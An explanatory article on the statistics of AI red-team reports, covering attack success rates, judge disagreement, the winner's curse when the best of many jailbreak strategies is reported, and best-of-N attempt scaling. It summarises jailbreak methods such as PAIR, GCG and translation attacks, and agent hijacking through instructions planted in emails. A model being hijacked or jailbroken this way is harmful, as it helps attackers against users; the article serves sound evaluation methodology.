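# Selection bias when red-team reports highlight the strongest of many attack strategies

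## What a red-team report measures

AI red teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system to find out how people could make it misbehave. A red team usually tries many attack strategies, and its report often leads with the one that scored best, for example "the strongest attack succeeded on 60% of harmful requests." This creates selection bias, because the team picked the strategy for its score and part of that score was luck. The published percentage therefore tends to be higher than the rate the strategy would reach on new requests. How much higher, and what the team should do about it, depends on what the percentage measures.

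### Proving a break and measuring a rate

The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines artificial intelligence red-teaming as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", often done under controlled conditions and together with the system's developers. But Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) objects in *What Does AI Red Teaming Actually Mean* that people apply the term to every kind of AI testing. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) finds no consensus on the scope of the work or on the criteria for assessing it.

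The term "red teaming" covers two different jobs, which causes some of the confusion. Traditionally, red teams looked for examples: transcripts of a system doing something its developer had tried to prevent. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a kind of "existence proof", valuable for revealing problems nobody had thought to look for and complete without statistics. Increasingly, red teams also publish percentages, which readers use to decide whether one system is safer than another or whether a fix worked. This second job is measurement, and it requires much more care than finding an example.

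### From attacks to a success rate

A red-team report usually gives a percentage called the attack success rate (ASR). To measure it, a red team needs a set of harmful requests, a target system, an attack strategy and a judge.

The requests are ones the system should refuse, such as a request for help building a phishing website. Sets vary widely in size. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) used 50 requests, while *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) used 7,826 across ten categories of harm. The target system is a model together with its configuration: the standing instructions it receives, the degree of randomness in its output, and the length limit on its answers. Changing any of these makes it a different target for measurement purposes.

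An attack strategy is one fixed way of attacking a system, including its settings, that the team can run on many requests. Some strategies are simple, such as placing the request inside a fictional story. In others, a second AI model rewrites the request each time the target refuses. The definition includes settings because they can matter as much as the basic idea. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran PAIR, a well-known rewriting attack, with three prompt templates and one to three rounds of rewriting. The success rates of these nine strategies ranged from 17% to 69% against the open-weight model Mistral-7B. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) also warns that a published rate may reflect only one configuration of a larger family.

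The judge is the person, classifier or language model that decides whether a response counts as a success. With its verdicts in hand, the calculation is a division:

ASR = (requests that the attack broke) / (requests tested)

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name "attack success rate" (ASR) is misleading, because the ASR is normally the fraction of requests that are broken, not the fraction of individual attacks that succeed. The two are the same when a strategy gets one attempt per request. When it gets several, and a request counts as broken if any of them succeeds (best-of-N attempts), the same strategy has a higher ASR, so an ASR means little without the number of attempts.

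An attack's measured success rate depends heavily on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues tested a strategy that translates requests into languages with little training data, using 50 requests and three models. A judge that only checked for the absence of stock refusal phrases counted 144 successes out of 150 (96.0%), while a language model that scored the responses for specificity and convincingness counted 4 (2.7%). The researchers then read the final responses from one of the three models and found that in 31 of 50 cases it had only translated the request back into English, which avoids the refusal phrases but provides no harmful help. Even much better judges disagree. Franco used a panel of five frontier models and required at least four of the five votes for a success, which gave a rate of 8.19% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 over two kinds of attack. Requiring only one vote would have given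 9.91%, and requiring all five would have given 4.11%.

Not every success is due to the attack, because some systems comply with some harmful requests without one. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, Vicuna complied with 24% of the unmodified requests, as scored by a language-model judge. The MLCommons benchmark therefore pairs each attack success rate (ASR) with the rate of unsafe responses to the unmodified requests.

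### Estimate, estimand and standard error

Suppose a strategy succeeds on 30 of 100 requests. The 30% is a fact about those requests, on that day, with that judge, but hardly anyone reads a red-team report to learn about those 100 requests in particular. Statisticians distinguish the estimate, the number computed from the data, from the estimand, the true quantity it is meant to estimate. Chouldechova and colleagues explain the difference with a clinical trial. If 65% of the trial patients on a new treatment survive for three years, that is a fact about those patients, but a doctor wants to know the survival rate among patients outside the trial.

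For a red team, the matching quantity is a strategy's true rate, which is the probability that it breaks a request drawn at random from the wider population of similar requests, under the same conditions and with an ideal judge who never misapplies the criteria. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, similarly treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a large, unseen population. A red team could instead estimate the rate on only the requests it tested. NIST's *New Report* (2026) on statistical models for AI evaluation distinguishes performance on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from performance on the broader population of similar questions, and shows that the uncertainty differs between the two. For safety, the broader quantity is usually the one that matters, since real attackers have their own requests.

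How far is the estimate likely to be from the true rate? The standard error is the typical distance between them that comes from testing a limited sample. For a true rate p and n independent requests, one attempt each, it is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

With a true rate of 30% and 100 requests, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100) = 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points. The team does not know the true rate, so it uses the measured rate instead. The conventional 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so a measured 30% is compatible with a true rate from about 21% to 39%. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of requests, so the team needs 400 requests to halve it. At a rate of 30%, 50 requests give a standard error of 6.5 points, while Franco's 7,826 requests, with a rate near 9%, give about 0.3 points.

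Miller shows that this error comes partly from which requests happened to be in the sample and partly from which response the model happened to give to each. Averaging over several responses per request reduces only the second part. The formula also assumes that the requests are independent, but many are not, because the people who write test sets tend to produce variations on the same idea. On one reading-comprehension test with several questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error.

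A measurement can have a small standard error and still be wrong, because the standard error doesn't account for the judge's mistakes or badly chosen requests. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten "political activities" requests in one published test set and concluded that complying with only one of them would clearly violate the provider's policy. Adding more requests like these would have reduced the standard error without making the test a better measure of policy violations.

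### Five questions behind one sentence

A reader could take the sentence "the strongest attack reached 60%" as an answer to any of these:

1. Does any break exist?
2. What is the true rate of the strategy that the report names?
3. What is the highest true rate among all the strategies tested?
4. What share of requests does at least one of the tested strategies break?
5. What is the worst that any attacker could do?

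An invented example shows that the answers differ. A red team runs three strategies on ten requests, with one attempt per request and a judge who makes no mistakes. The last column gives each strategy's true success rate in the wider population, a figure a real team never knows.

| Strategy | Requests broken | Measured rate | True rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 60% | 45% |
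| B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 | 50% | 50% |
| C | 1, 8, 9 | 30% | 30% |
| At least one of the three | 1 to 9 | 90% | 80% |

The report leads with strategy A's 60%. A break certainly exists, but the 60% doesn't match any of the other quantities the report might be taken to measure. Strategy A's true rate is 45%. The highest true rate among the three is 50%, for strategy B, which the headline leaves out. Union coverage, the share of requests that at least one strategy breaks, is 80% in the population and 90% on these ten requests. The table gives only a lower bound on the worst that any attacker could do, because someone with time to run all three strategies breaks 80% of requests, and an untried fourth strategy might break the rest.

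The four rates have a fixed order. The named strategy cannot have a higher true rate than the best strategy tested, the best strategy cannot break more requests than all of them together, and an attacker free to use any method can at least use all of these. The gaps between the rates can be wide. In the PAIR experiment by Maple and colleagues, the best template broke 69% of the 100 requests on Mistral-7B with three rounds of rewriting, while at least one of the three templates broke 88%. A developer who studied only the best template's successes would have missed 19 requests that the other two could break.

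The gap between tested attacks and possible ones can be even wider. NIST's *Technical Blog* (2025) on agent hijacking describes tests of an AI agent built on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email, so that the agent carries out the attacker's task instead of the user's. The strongest attack from an existing test suite succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from NIST and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, and the strongest succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had not used to develop it. Even if the 11% rate was accurate for the attack that produced it, it greatly understated what attackers could do.

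The estimands that Chouldechova and colleagues collect from the literature include the expected value of the highest measured rate, on the same requests used to build and choose the attack. A team that adopts this target gets an unbiased headline figure by construction, but the target describes the system poorly. It generally rises with the number of strategies tested, so a team could raise it by adding variants of one mediocre attack while the system stayed exactly as vulnerable as before.

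### Where the selection does its damage

Picking the strongest attack does little harm to the claim that a break exists. If a team tried 500 strategies and 499 failed, the system still gave the dangerous answer to the one that worked. However, the judge may have mistaken a harmless response for a harmful one, which is bound to happen sometimes over thousands of attempts. Franco's panel re-examined the responses that an automatic scorer had flagged during the attacks and upheld between 15.5% and 93.8% of them, depending on the model and the kind of attack. The team therefore has to reproduce the break by running the same attack again and reading the whole response, after which the number of failed strategies hardly matters. The attack need not work every time, since a break that occurs on one attempt in fifty is still a break.

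The measured 60% tends to overstate the true rate of the named strategy, A, because the team chose A after seeing that it had the highest rate in the column. If the team had settled on A before the test, 60% would have been a fair estimate, off by about 16 points in a typical run of ten requests but with no tendency to err upward. On another ten requests, A might have broken four and B six, and the report would have led with B. Because each report leads with the strategy that scored highest, which is often one that got lucky, the errors don't cancel out over many such reports. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Reproducing the breaks does not correct the figure, because the requests A has already broken are the ones on which it may have been lucky.

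## Why the highest of many measured rates is too high

The winner's curse takes its name from auctions. In 1971 three petroleum engineers used the idea to explain why oil companies earned so little on the offshore leases they won. Each company estimated how much oil lay under a tract, and the tract usually went to the company with the highest estimate, which had often overestimated the most. The winners would have overpaid even if every company's estimates were right on average.

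Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the same thing happens without an auction. Anyone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect its true value to be lower than that estimate, even if each estimate on its own is unbiased. This applies to a red team that leads with its highest-scoring strategy. Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse doesn't make the choice a bad one. The highest-scoring strategy is usually a sensible one to put first, but its measured rate is likely to be too high.

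### Where the bias comes from

Suppose two strategies both have a true rate of 30%, and a test of either one is equally likely to come out at 25% or 35%. Each measurement is right on average. A team that tests both and reports the higher figure will report 25% only if both tests come out low, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise it will report 35%. The average report is therefore 32.5%, and the extra 2.5 percentage points come entirely from choosing the higher figure.

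The general argument needs a little notation. Write pᵢ for the true rate of strategy i, p̂ᵢ for its measured rate, and E[...] for the average over many repetitions of the whole test. Each measured rate is right on average, so E[p̂ᵢ] = pᵢ. The maximum is a convex function, and for convex functions Jensen's inequality states that the average of the function is at least the function of the averages. Hence

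E[max p̂ᵢ] ≥ max E[p̂ᵢ] = max pᵢ

On average, then, the highest measured rate is at least as high as the highest true rate. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a proof that does without convexity. Let w be the strategy that wins the test and b the strategy that is truly best. In every single test,

p̂_w − p_w ≥ p̂_w − p_b ≥ p̂_b − p_b

The left inequality holds because no strategy has a higher true rate than b, and the right one holds because no strategy has a higher measured rate than w. The last expression is the error in measuring b, which averages zero, so the other two average zero or more. They average more than zero whenever another strategy has some chance of getting a higher measured rate than b.

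This proof requires each measured rate to be right on average before the selection. The errors don't have to follow a normal distribution, and the strategies don't have to be independent. If the judge counts harmless answers as successes, that error adds to the selection bias.

### How large the bias is

The inequality gives the direction of the bias but not its size. For the size, start with the simplest situation: m strategies with the same true rate, independent measurements, and errors that roughly follow a normal distribution with standard error SE. Then

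bias = SE × κ(m)

where κ(m) is the expected maximum of m independent draws from a standard normal distribution:

κ(m) = m ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)^(m−1) dz

Here φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of the area under the curve to the left of z. The integral weights each value z by the chance that one draw lands there and the other m − 1 fall below it, multiplied by m because any of the draws could be the highest. The right-hand column below applies the formula to strategies with a true rate of 30% and 100 requests each, which gives a standard error of 4.6 percentage points.

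| Strategies tested (m) | κ(m) | Bias in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.1 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 8.6 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 10.3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 11.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 14.9 |

The values for large m can be checked against tables of the expected range, which is the average distance between the highest and lowest draws. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives an expected range of 5.015 for 100 draws, and by symmetry the expected maximum is half that, about 2.51.

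Going from one strategy to ten adds 7 points to the bias, and going from ten to a hundred adds only another 4.4. Nobel (2023), in *Gaussian Extreme Values*, gives the bound behind this slow growth, which is that κ(m) never exceeds √(2 ln m), even if the draws depend on each other. People sometimes use this bound as if it were κ(m) itself, which is a mistake for the numbers of strategies that red teams usually try. For four options the bound is 1.67, as Hu and Tang point out in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), while the correct value is 1.03.

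A reader who isn't sure whether a team tried 50 strategies or 100 can therefore still estimate the bias to within about a point. Adding requests reduces the bias more than dropping strategies does. With 20 strategies, quadrupling the requests halves the bias to 4.3 points. Cutting the strategies from 20 to 5 only lowers it to 5.3 points, and the team would lose whatever the other 15 might have found.

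The bias grows slowly, but it can still distort comparisons between systems. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes simulations that compare two equally good AI systems by the best result each gets from a search over a set of options. The system with the larger set scored higher in 71–88% of trials, depending on the sizes of the two sets. The inflation grew from 1.5 points with 3 options to 4.0 points with 50, a ratio of about 2.7, which matches the ratio of 2.25 to 0.85 in the table above. For the same reason, a system attacked with 50 strategies will tend to look more vulnerable than an equally robust one attacked with three.

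The formula also assumes that every strategy got the same number of requests. Red teams often try a new idea on a few requests and run established attacks on many more. Suppose ten strategies get 25 requests each, ten others get 400 each, and all twenty have a true success rate of 30%. On average, the highest measured rate will be about 44% in the lightly tested group and about 33.5% in the heavily tested group. The strategy the report highlights will therefore nearly always be one that was tested on only 25 requests.

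The normal approximation is good for mid-range rates but gets worse near 0% and 100%. If 20 strategies against a well-defended system each have a true rate of 1% and are each tested on 100 requests, the formula predicts a highest measured rate of 2.9%. The exact binomial calculation gives 3.2%, because a rate near zero has more room to err upward than downward. A team that distrusts the approximation can use a worst-case bound. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, proved that with independent errors of any distribution, the bias cannot exceed √((m − 1)/(2m)) times the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors. For 20 strategies with standard errors of 4.6 points, the bias is at most about 14 points, compared with 8.6 if the errors are normal.

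### Twenty strategies with a hundred requests each

For example, a red team might test 20 strategies, each on a separate sample of 100 requests, with one attempt per request and a judge that makes no errors.

In case A, all 20 strategies have a true success rate of 30%. The highest measured rate averages about 38.6%, which is the true 30% plus the 8.6 points from the table. The winning strategy's lead over the others is entirely luck, and if the team ran it on another 100 requests, it would succeed on an average of 30.

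In case B, some strategies really are better than others. Their true rates come from a Beta(6,14) distribution, a bell-like curve between 0 and 100% with a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of 10 points. About two-thirds of strategies drawn from it have true rates between 20% and 40%. A typical winner now breaks 51 of its 100 requests. To find how much of the 51% is luck, it helps to know that a Beta(6,14) distribution has the same arithmetical effect as a record of 20 earlier requests, 6 of which the strategy broke. Adding the new results to that record gives the average true rate of strategies that score 51 out of 100:

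(6 + 51) / (20 + 100) = 47.5%

So the headline rate of 51% is about 3.5 points too high. The winner in case B leads the average strategy by 21 points, compared with 8.6 in case A, but its bias is less than half as large.

The reason is that differences between measured rates have two causes. In case B the true rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the noise of testing adds about 4.5 points. Variances add, so the measured rates have a variance of 100 + 20 = 120, and five-sixths of it reflects real differences. The winner's lead splits in the same proportion: 17.5 of the 21 points are real and 3.5 are luck. Hu and Tang write this as a formula,

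bias = (1 − h²) × σ × κ(m)

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured rates and h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences. For case B it gives (1/6) × 10.95 × 1.87 = 3.4 points, slightly below 3.5 because the Beta distribution is not quite normal. In case A there are no real differences, h² is zero, and the formula reduces to SE × κ(m).

In case A, only luck can lift a strategy to the top. In case B, a strategy with a true rate of 25% will hardly ever win, so the winner is usually one of a few strong strategies, which need less luck to win. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. If the values are equal, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.85 standard errors on average. The excess falls to 0.54 when neighbouring values are one standard error apart, and to 0.07 when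 they are three apart.

For a given amount of noise, the bias is therefore largest when all the strategies have the same true rate, so the table overstates it for any team whose strategies differ. A reader who sees only the winner's rate can't tell which case applies, because a reported 40% could come from one good strategy or from twenty mediocre ones. If the team had published all 20 measured rates, the reader could tell from their spread, which would be about 4.6 points if noise were the only cause and about 11 points in case B.

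### When all strategies face the same requests

Most red teams write one set of requests and run every strategy on it, rather than drawing a separate sample for each. If the set happens to contain many easy requests, every strategy scores too high, but none gains an advantage over the others.

To see what this does to the bias, suppose that the errors of any two strategies have the same correlation r. Each error then splits into a part that all strategies share and a part of its own:

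errorᵢ = SE × (√r · Y + √(1 − r) · Uᵢ)

where Y and all the Uᵢ are independent standard normal draws. Y raises or lowers every strategy by the same amount, so it has no influence on which one wins, and it averages zero. Only the individual parts are left to produce a bias:

bias = √(1 − r) × SE × κ(m)

*Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution* (Owen and Steck, 1962) shows how to reduce the correlated problem to the independent one, and *The Moments of the Maximum of Normally Distributed Dependent Values* (Aksomaitis and Burauskaitė-Harju, 2009) uses the split shown here. In the example of two strategies that each come out at 25% or 35%, r is 1 if both always come out high together or low together. The average report is then 30%, and selection causes no bias.

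In case A, results could be correlated because some requests resist every strategy. Suppose half of all requests never work with any of the 20 strategies, and the other half work 60% of the time with each. Every strategy still has a true rate of 30%. Two strategies both break the same request with probability 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.18, compared with 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 if their results were independent. Dividing the excess of 0.09 by the variance of a single result, 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, gives a correlation of 0.43. This multiplies the bias by √(1 − 0.43) ≈ 0.76, reducing it from 8.6 points to 6.5, so the winner's measured rate is 36.5% instead of 38.6%.

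Another way to express this is the effective number of strategies, the number of independent strategies that would produce the same selection bias as the correlated ones actually tested. It is the m_eff that solves

κ(m_eff) = √(1 − r) × κ(m)

With 20 strategies and a correlation of 0.43, the right-hand side is 1.41 and the effective number of strategies is about 8. With a correlation of 0.9, the effective number is about 2. Twenty wordings of the same fictional story probably succeed and fail on much the same requests, so trying all of them inflates the headline rate far less than trying twenty unrelated methods with the same true rates. A reader who counts them as twenty will correct too much. The effective number also depends on the requests, since any group of strategies will tend to succeed and fail on the same ones if the set mixes very easy and very hard requests.

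The correlation removes only the error that comes from selection. Each strategy's standard error is still 4.6 points, and with a shared set of requests, all 20 measured rates can easily be 5 points too high at once.

Viakhirev and colleagues compared shared and separate test questions on an ordinary benchmark, using eight configurations of one small language model. They measured how far the best measured accuracy exceeded the best true accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, the excess was 3.1 points when all eight configurations answered the same 64 questions and 18.9 points when the 64 were split into eight questions each. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of sharing, because answering 64 questions instead of 8 alone makes a configuration's standard error 2.8 times smaller. A red team that has few good requests but can run them many times is still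 better off using every request on every strategy. If model calls are the scarce resource, the gain from sharing is only the factor √(1 − r).

### Two biases and the regret between them

So far "the bias" has meant the gap between the winner's measured rate and its own true rate. Jensen's inequality, however, is about a different gap, the one between the winner's measured rate and the best true rate. In case A these are the same, because every strategy has the same true rate. In general they are not, and Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, give them separate names. They write about companies that test several versions of a product or policy and adopt the one that did best, but the definitions carry over directly:

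selective bias = p̂_w − p_w (the winner's measured rate minus its own true rate)

global bias = p̂_w − p_b (the winner's measured rate minus the best true rate)

regret = p_b − p_w (the best true rate minus the winner's true rate)

Subtracting the global bias from the selective bias cancels the measured rate:

(p̂_w − p_w) − (p̂_w − p_b) = p_b − p_w

So selective bias minus global bias equals regret, both in every test and on average. Because regret is never negative, selective bias is always at least as large as global bias.

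In the earlier ten-request example, strategy A had the highest measured rate, 60%, but its true rate was 45%. The highest true rate of any strategy was 50%. The selective bias is therefore 15 points (60 − 45), the global bias is 10 points (60 − 50), and the regret is 5 points (50 − 45).

For case B, the three quantities have to be averages over many tests, including tests where the winner scores above or below the typical 51%. The winner's measured rate, which is the headline figure, then averages 52.0%, its true rate 48.3%, and the highest of the 20 true rates 50.1%. The headline therefore overstates the winner's true rate by 3.7 points (the selective bias), nearly twice the 1.9 points by which it overstates the highest true rate (the global bias). The regret, which is the gap between those two true rates, is 1.8 points.

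Which bias matters depends on what the reader wants to know. A developer deciding how urgently to block the named attack needs that attack's true rate, so the selective bias matters. The global bias matters to someone who wants to know how strong the best of the tested attacks is, whichever it is. Regret is the developer's loss from working on the named attack when another is stronger, and adjusting the headline figure does not reduce it. Berman and colleagues found in simulations that a correction can do well on one of these quantities and badly on another.

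The global and selective biases are easy to confuse, and Smith and Winkler may have done so. For three options one standard error apart, their 2006 table gave an expected disappointment of 0.22 standard errors. A correction a year later raised it to 0.54 and attributed the mistake to an error in the simulation model. The old figures look like the global bias and the new ones like the selective bias, because the differences between them match the regret. For example, when the options are two standard errors apart, the best one fails to get the highest estimate 8% of the time. The middle option, which is worth two standard errors less, almost always takes its place. The average regret is therefore 0.16, which is the difference between the corrected 0.21 and the original 0.05.

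### Choosing the defence with the lowest rate

Developers introduce the opposite bias when they try several defences, such as versions of a safety filter, measure the ASR against each, and deploy the one with the lowest. By the same reasoning as above, the lowest measured rate is, on average, no higher than the lowest true rate, so the chosen defence tends to look more robust than it is.

Using the numbers from case A, suppose a developer tests 20 defences on 100 requests each, and an attacker's true success rate is 30% against every one of them. The lowest measured success rate will be about 21.4% on average. A developer who publishes that figure reports an improvement of almost a third over the typical defence when none exists. A commenter on Gelman's article notes that builders who bid for contracts know this problem, because the lowest bidder has often underestimated the costs and stands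 to lose money. In machine learning, Viakhirev and colleagues cite work going back to 2006 showing that the lowest error rate among several tuned models is too optimistic.

When the true rates are close to zero, the bias is small in percentage points because a measured rate cannot fall below zero. Viakhirev and colleagues found the same effect near 100% in three groups of classifiers, all more than 95% accurate, which they tested on eight items each. Under a normal model, the best measured accuracy would be 7.6 to 7.9 points too high, but it was actually 2.1 to 2.4 points too high. A small bias can still mislead readers. If 20 defences each let through 2% of attacks and the developer tests each on a separate set of 100 requests, there is a 94% chance that at least one of them shows no breaks at all. "No successful attacks in 100 attempts" sounds like a different kind of result from 2%, but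 here the difference would be due to chance.

This version of the bias is also more dangerous, because a developer who overestimates a defence may put it into use without the further protection it needs. Overestimating an attack may lead the developer to waste some effort.

Many evaluations combine both choices, for instance when a developer runs many attacks on each of several defences and picks the defence whose strongest attack succeeded least often. The first choice raises the reported rate and the second lowers it, but the two biases need not cancel. With 20 defences, 20 attacks on each, a true success rate of 30% for every attack on every defence, and independent errors, the highest measured rate for a given defence averages 38.6%. Picking the defence where this figure is lowest reduces it to about 34.6%, which is still too high. With fewer attacks and more defences, the reported figure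 would fall below 30%, so a reader who knows only the final number cannot tell whether it is too high or too low.

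## How repeated attempts and judge errors raise the number

A red team can also get a higher success rate from an attack by running it several times on each request. The resulting best-of-N rate measures how often at least one of N attempts works. That rate can be exactly right, so this increase is different from the winner's curse, although people often confuse the two.

Testing more requests reduces the inflation from picking the luckiest strategy, but not the increase from repeated attempts. In case A, where all 20 strategies have a true rate of 30%, raising the number of requests per strategy from 100 to 10,000 lowers the average headline rate from 38.6% to about 30.9%, because chance then has little effect on the measured rates. If the team instead picks one of these strategies and runs it 20 times on every request, and each attempt has a 30% chance of working on every request, it will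 break 99.9% of the requests, however many it tests.

Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one paper uses "Top-1" for the share of requests that at least one attempt breaks, which is a best-of-N rate, while another uses it for the highest success rate of any single attack template, a maximum that the winner's curse inflates.

### The arithmetic of N attempts

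Let p be the chance that one attempt breaks a particular request. The attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If an attack has a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% after 10 attempts, about 60% after 90 and 98% after 392, even though the attack gets no better.

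This formula describes one request, whereas the ASR covers many requests, some much harder than others. The team therefore has to apply the formula to each request separately and then take the average:

ASR(N) = average over requests i of [ 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^N ]

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) defines the same quantity, called pass@k, for AI systems in general. Putting the average p directly into the formula can give a badly wrong answer. In both columns below, a single attempt succeeds 1% of the time on average.

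| Attempts per request | Every request has a 1% chance | One request in ten has a 10% chance, the rest have none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 10% |

In the right-hand column, most attempts go to requests that will never break, and many of the others go to requests that have already broken. Because 1 − (1 − p)^N is concave in p, Jensen's inequality applies in the opposite direction from the maximum's case, so the true best-of-N rate is at most what the shortcut gives.

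A one-attempt success rate is therefore a poor guide to the rate at large N, which depends mostly on how many requests have a small but nonzero chance of breaking. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) analyzes repeated sampling in general. On any single problem, the chance of failing every time shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. The average over problems improves much more slowly if enough of them have a success rate close to zero. The paper proves that the negative logarithm of the average success rate follows a power law in N exactly when the distribution of one-attempt rates follows a power law near zero.

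### Comparing 392 attempts with one

Chouldechova and colleagues show how this arithmetic can distort a published comparison. In 2023, Huang and colleagues introduced the Generation Exploitation attack, which leaves the request unchanged and varies the model's sampling settings. They compared it with GCG, an attack that searches for a string of characters to add to the request. Against Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, Generation Exploitation had a success rate of 89% and GCG had 31%.

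The two figures measure different things. For Generation Exploitation, the researchers generated 8 responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. For GCG, they ran 500 steps of the search and judged a single response to the final string. If a request succeeds on only 1% of attempts, a set of 392 responses would almost always include a success, but a single response would almost never be one. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test that counts GCG as successful if any of 392 strings from its 500 steps succeeds.

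They also tested the effect of the sampling settings themselves by generating 49 responses per request under each setting. On the 13B model, the one-attempt rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's output is), but the best-of-49 rate climbed with temperature. More randomness made many requests less likely to break on a given attempt, but it raised the chance for others from practically zero to slightly above zero. The average therefore hardly changed, while more requests would eventually break.

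The third case from Chouldechova and colleagues is a comparison of 17 jailbreaks by Chu and colleagues. The jailbreaks got about 50 attempts per request, but the baseline of unmodified requests got only one. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline had a success rate of 31% and the best jailbreak reached 88%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unmodified requests 50 times each, at a temperature of 2.0, the success rate was 83%. Most of the other jailbreaks had scored below 60%.

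The result shows that a baseline with one attempt is far too weak for an attack with 50, but it does not show that the best jailbreak was barely better than asking repeatedly. The 83% and the 88% come from different judges, and a temperature of 2.0 is far above normal use. The request set also includes the mostly harmless "political activities" questions, so some of the 83% are probably not real breaks. The Llama 2 models are outdated, and their rates can't be applied to current systems, but comparing 50 attempts with one would mislead on any model.

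A sophisticated attack can still outperform plain resampling when both get the same number of attempts. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, found that resampling unmodified requests 50 times succeeded on 46% of them on Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024. A variant of GCG, also with 50 responses, succeeded on 84%, and even 1,000 plain resamples reached only 65%. The attack was clearly more effective per response, but less clearly so per unit of computation, because one step of a GCG search takes about as much computation as generating 92 responses, and the researchers ran 250 steps.

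### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Measuring a best-of-1,000 rate directly takes 1,000 responses per request, so evaluators would like to predict it from fewer. Measuring each request's success rate over, say, 100 attempts and putting it into the formula tends to underestimate the rate for hard requests. If a request has a true success rate of 0.5% per attempt, all 100 attempts will fail 61% of the time. The method then predicts a best-of-1,000 rate of zero, even though 1,000 attempts would produce at least one success more than 99% of the time.

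Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, propose a method called SABER that avoids this problem by estimating how success rates are distributed across all the requests. It assumes a Beta distribution with parameters α and β. Case B used the same kind of distribution for differences between strategies, but here it describes differences between requests under one strategy. SABER chooses the α and β that best explain how many attempts succeeded on each request. Averaging (1 − p)^N over the distribution then gives the share of requests that survive N attempts:

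1 − ASR(N) = Γ(α + β) Γ(β + N) / [ Γ(β) Γ(α + β + N) ]

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to numbers that are not whole. For large N this simplifies to a scaling law:

ASR(N) ≈ 1 − C × N^(−α), with C = Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)

Every tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the share of unbroken requests by 10^(−α). A small α means that many requests are close to unbreakable, so extra attempts raise the success rate slowly. One passage in the paper states this backwards. For example, a distribution with α = 0.1 and β = 9.9 has an average one-attempt success rate of 1%, like both columns of the table above. Its success rate is about 22% after 100 attempts and 37% after 1,000.

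The version that usually worked best in the experiments, the anchored estimator, removes C by starting from the rate that the team has already measured at n attempts:

ASR(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) × (n/N)^α

Suppose an attack has broken 75% of requests after 100 attempts and the fitted α is 0.37. Increasing to 1,000 attempts multiplies the unbroken 25% by 10^(−0.37) = 0.43. That leaves 10.7% unbroken, so the predicted success rate is 89.3%.

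Feng and colleagues tested the estimator on 159 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, using every combination of three attacks, two target models and two judges. They made 10,000 attempts per request in each of the twelve combinations, then used only 100 of them to predict the ASR at 1,000 attempts. The predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. The paper's introduction gives the average error as 1.25, but the abstract gives 1.66, which matches the average of the twelve errors in the results table. The largest error was 6 points, and the estimator tended to underestimate.

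The experiments also show that rankings can reverse as N grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack called ADV-LLM did better on the first attempt than one that makes random changes to the text of the request. The fitted distributions imply one-attempt success rates of about 27% and 15%. By 15 attempts the random changes had overtaken ADV-LLM, and at 1,000 they led by 92.6% to 75.2%. The order reversed because, under the fitted values of α, a tenfold increase in attempts leaves 69% of ADV-LLM's unbroken requests still unbroken, compared with 43% for the random changes.

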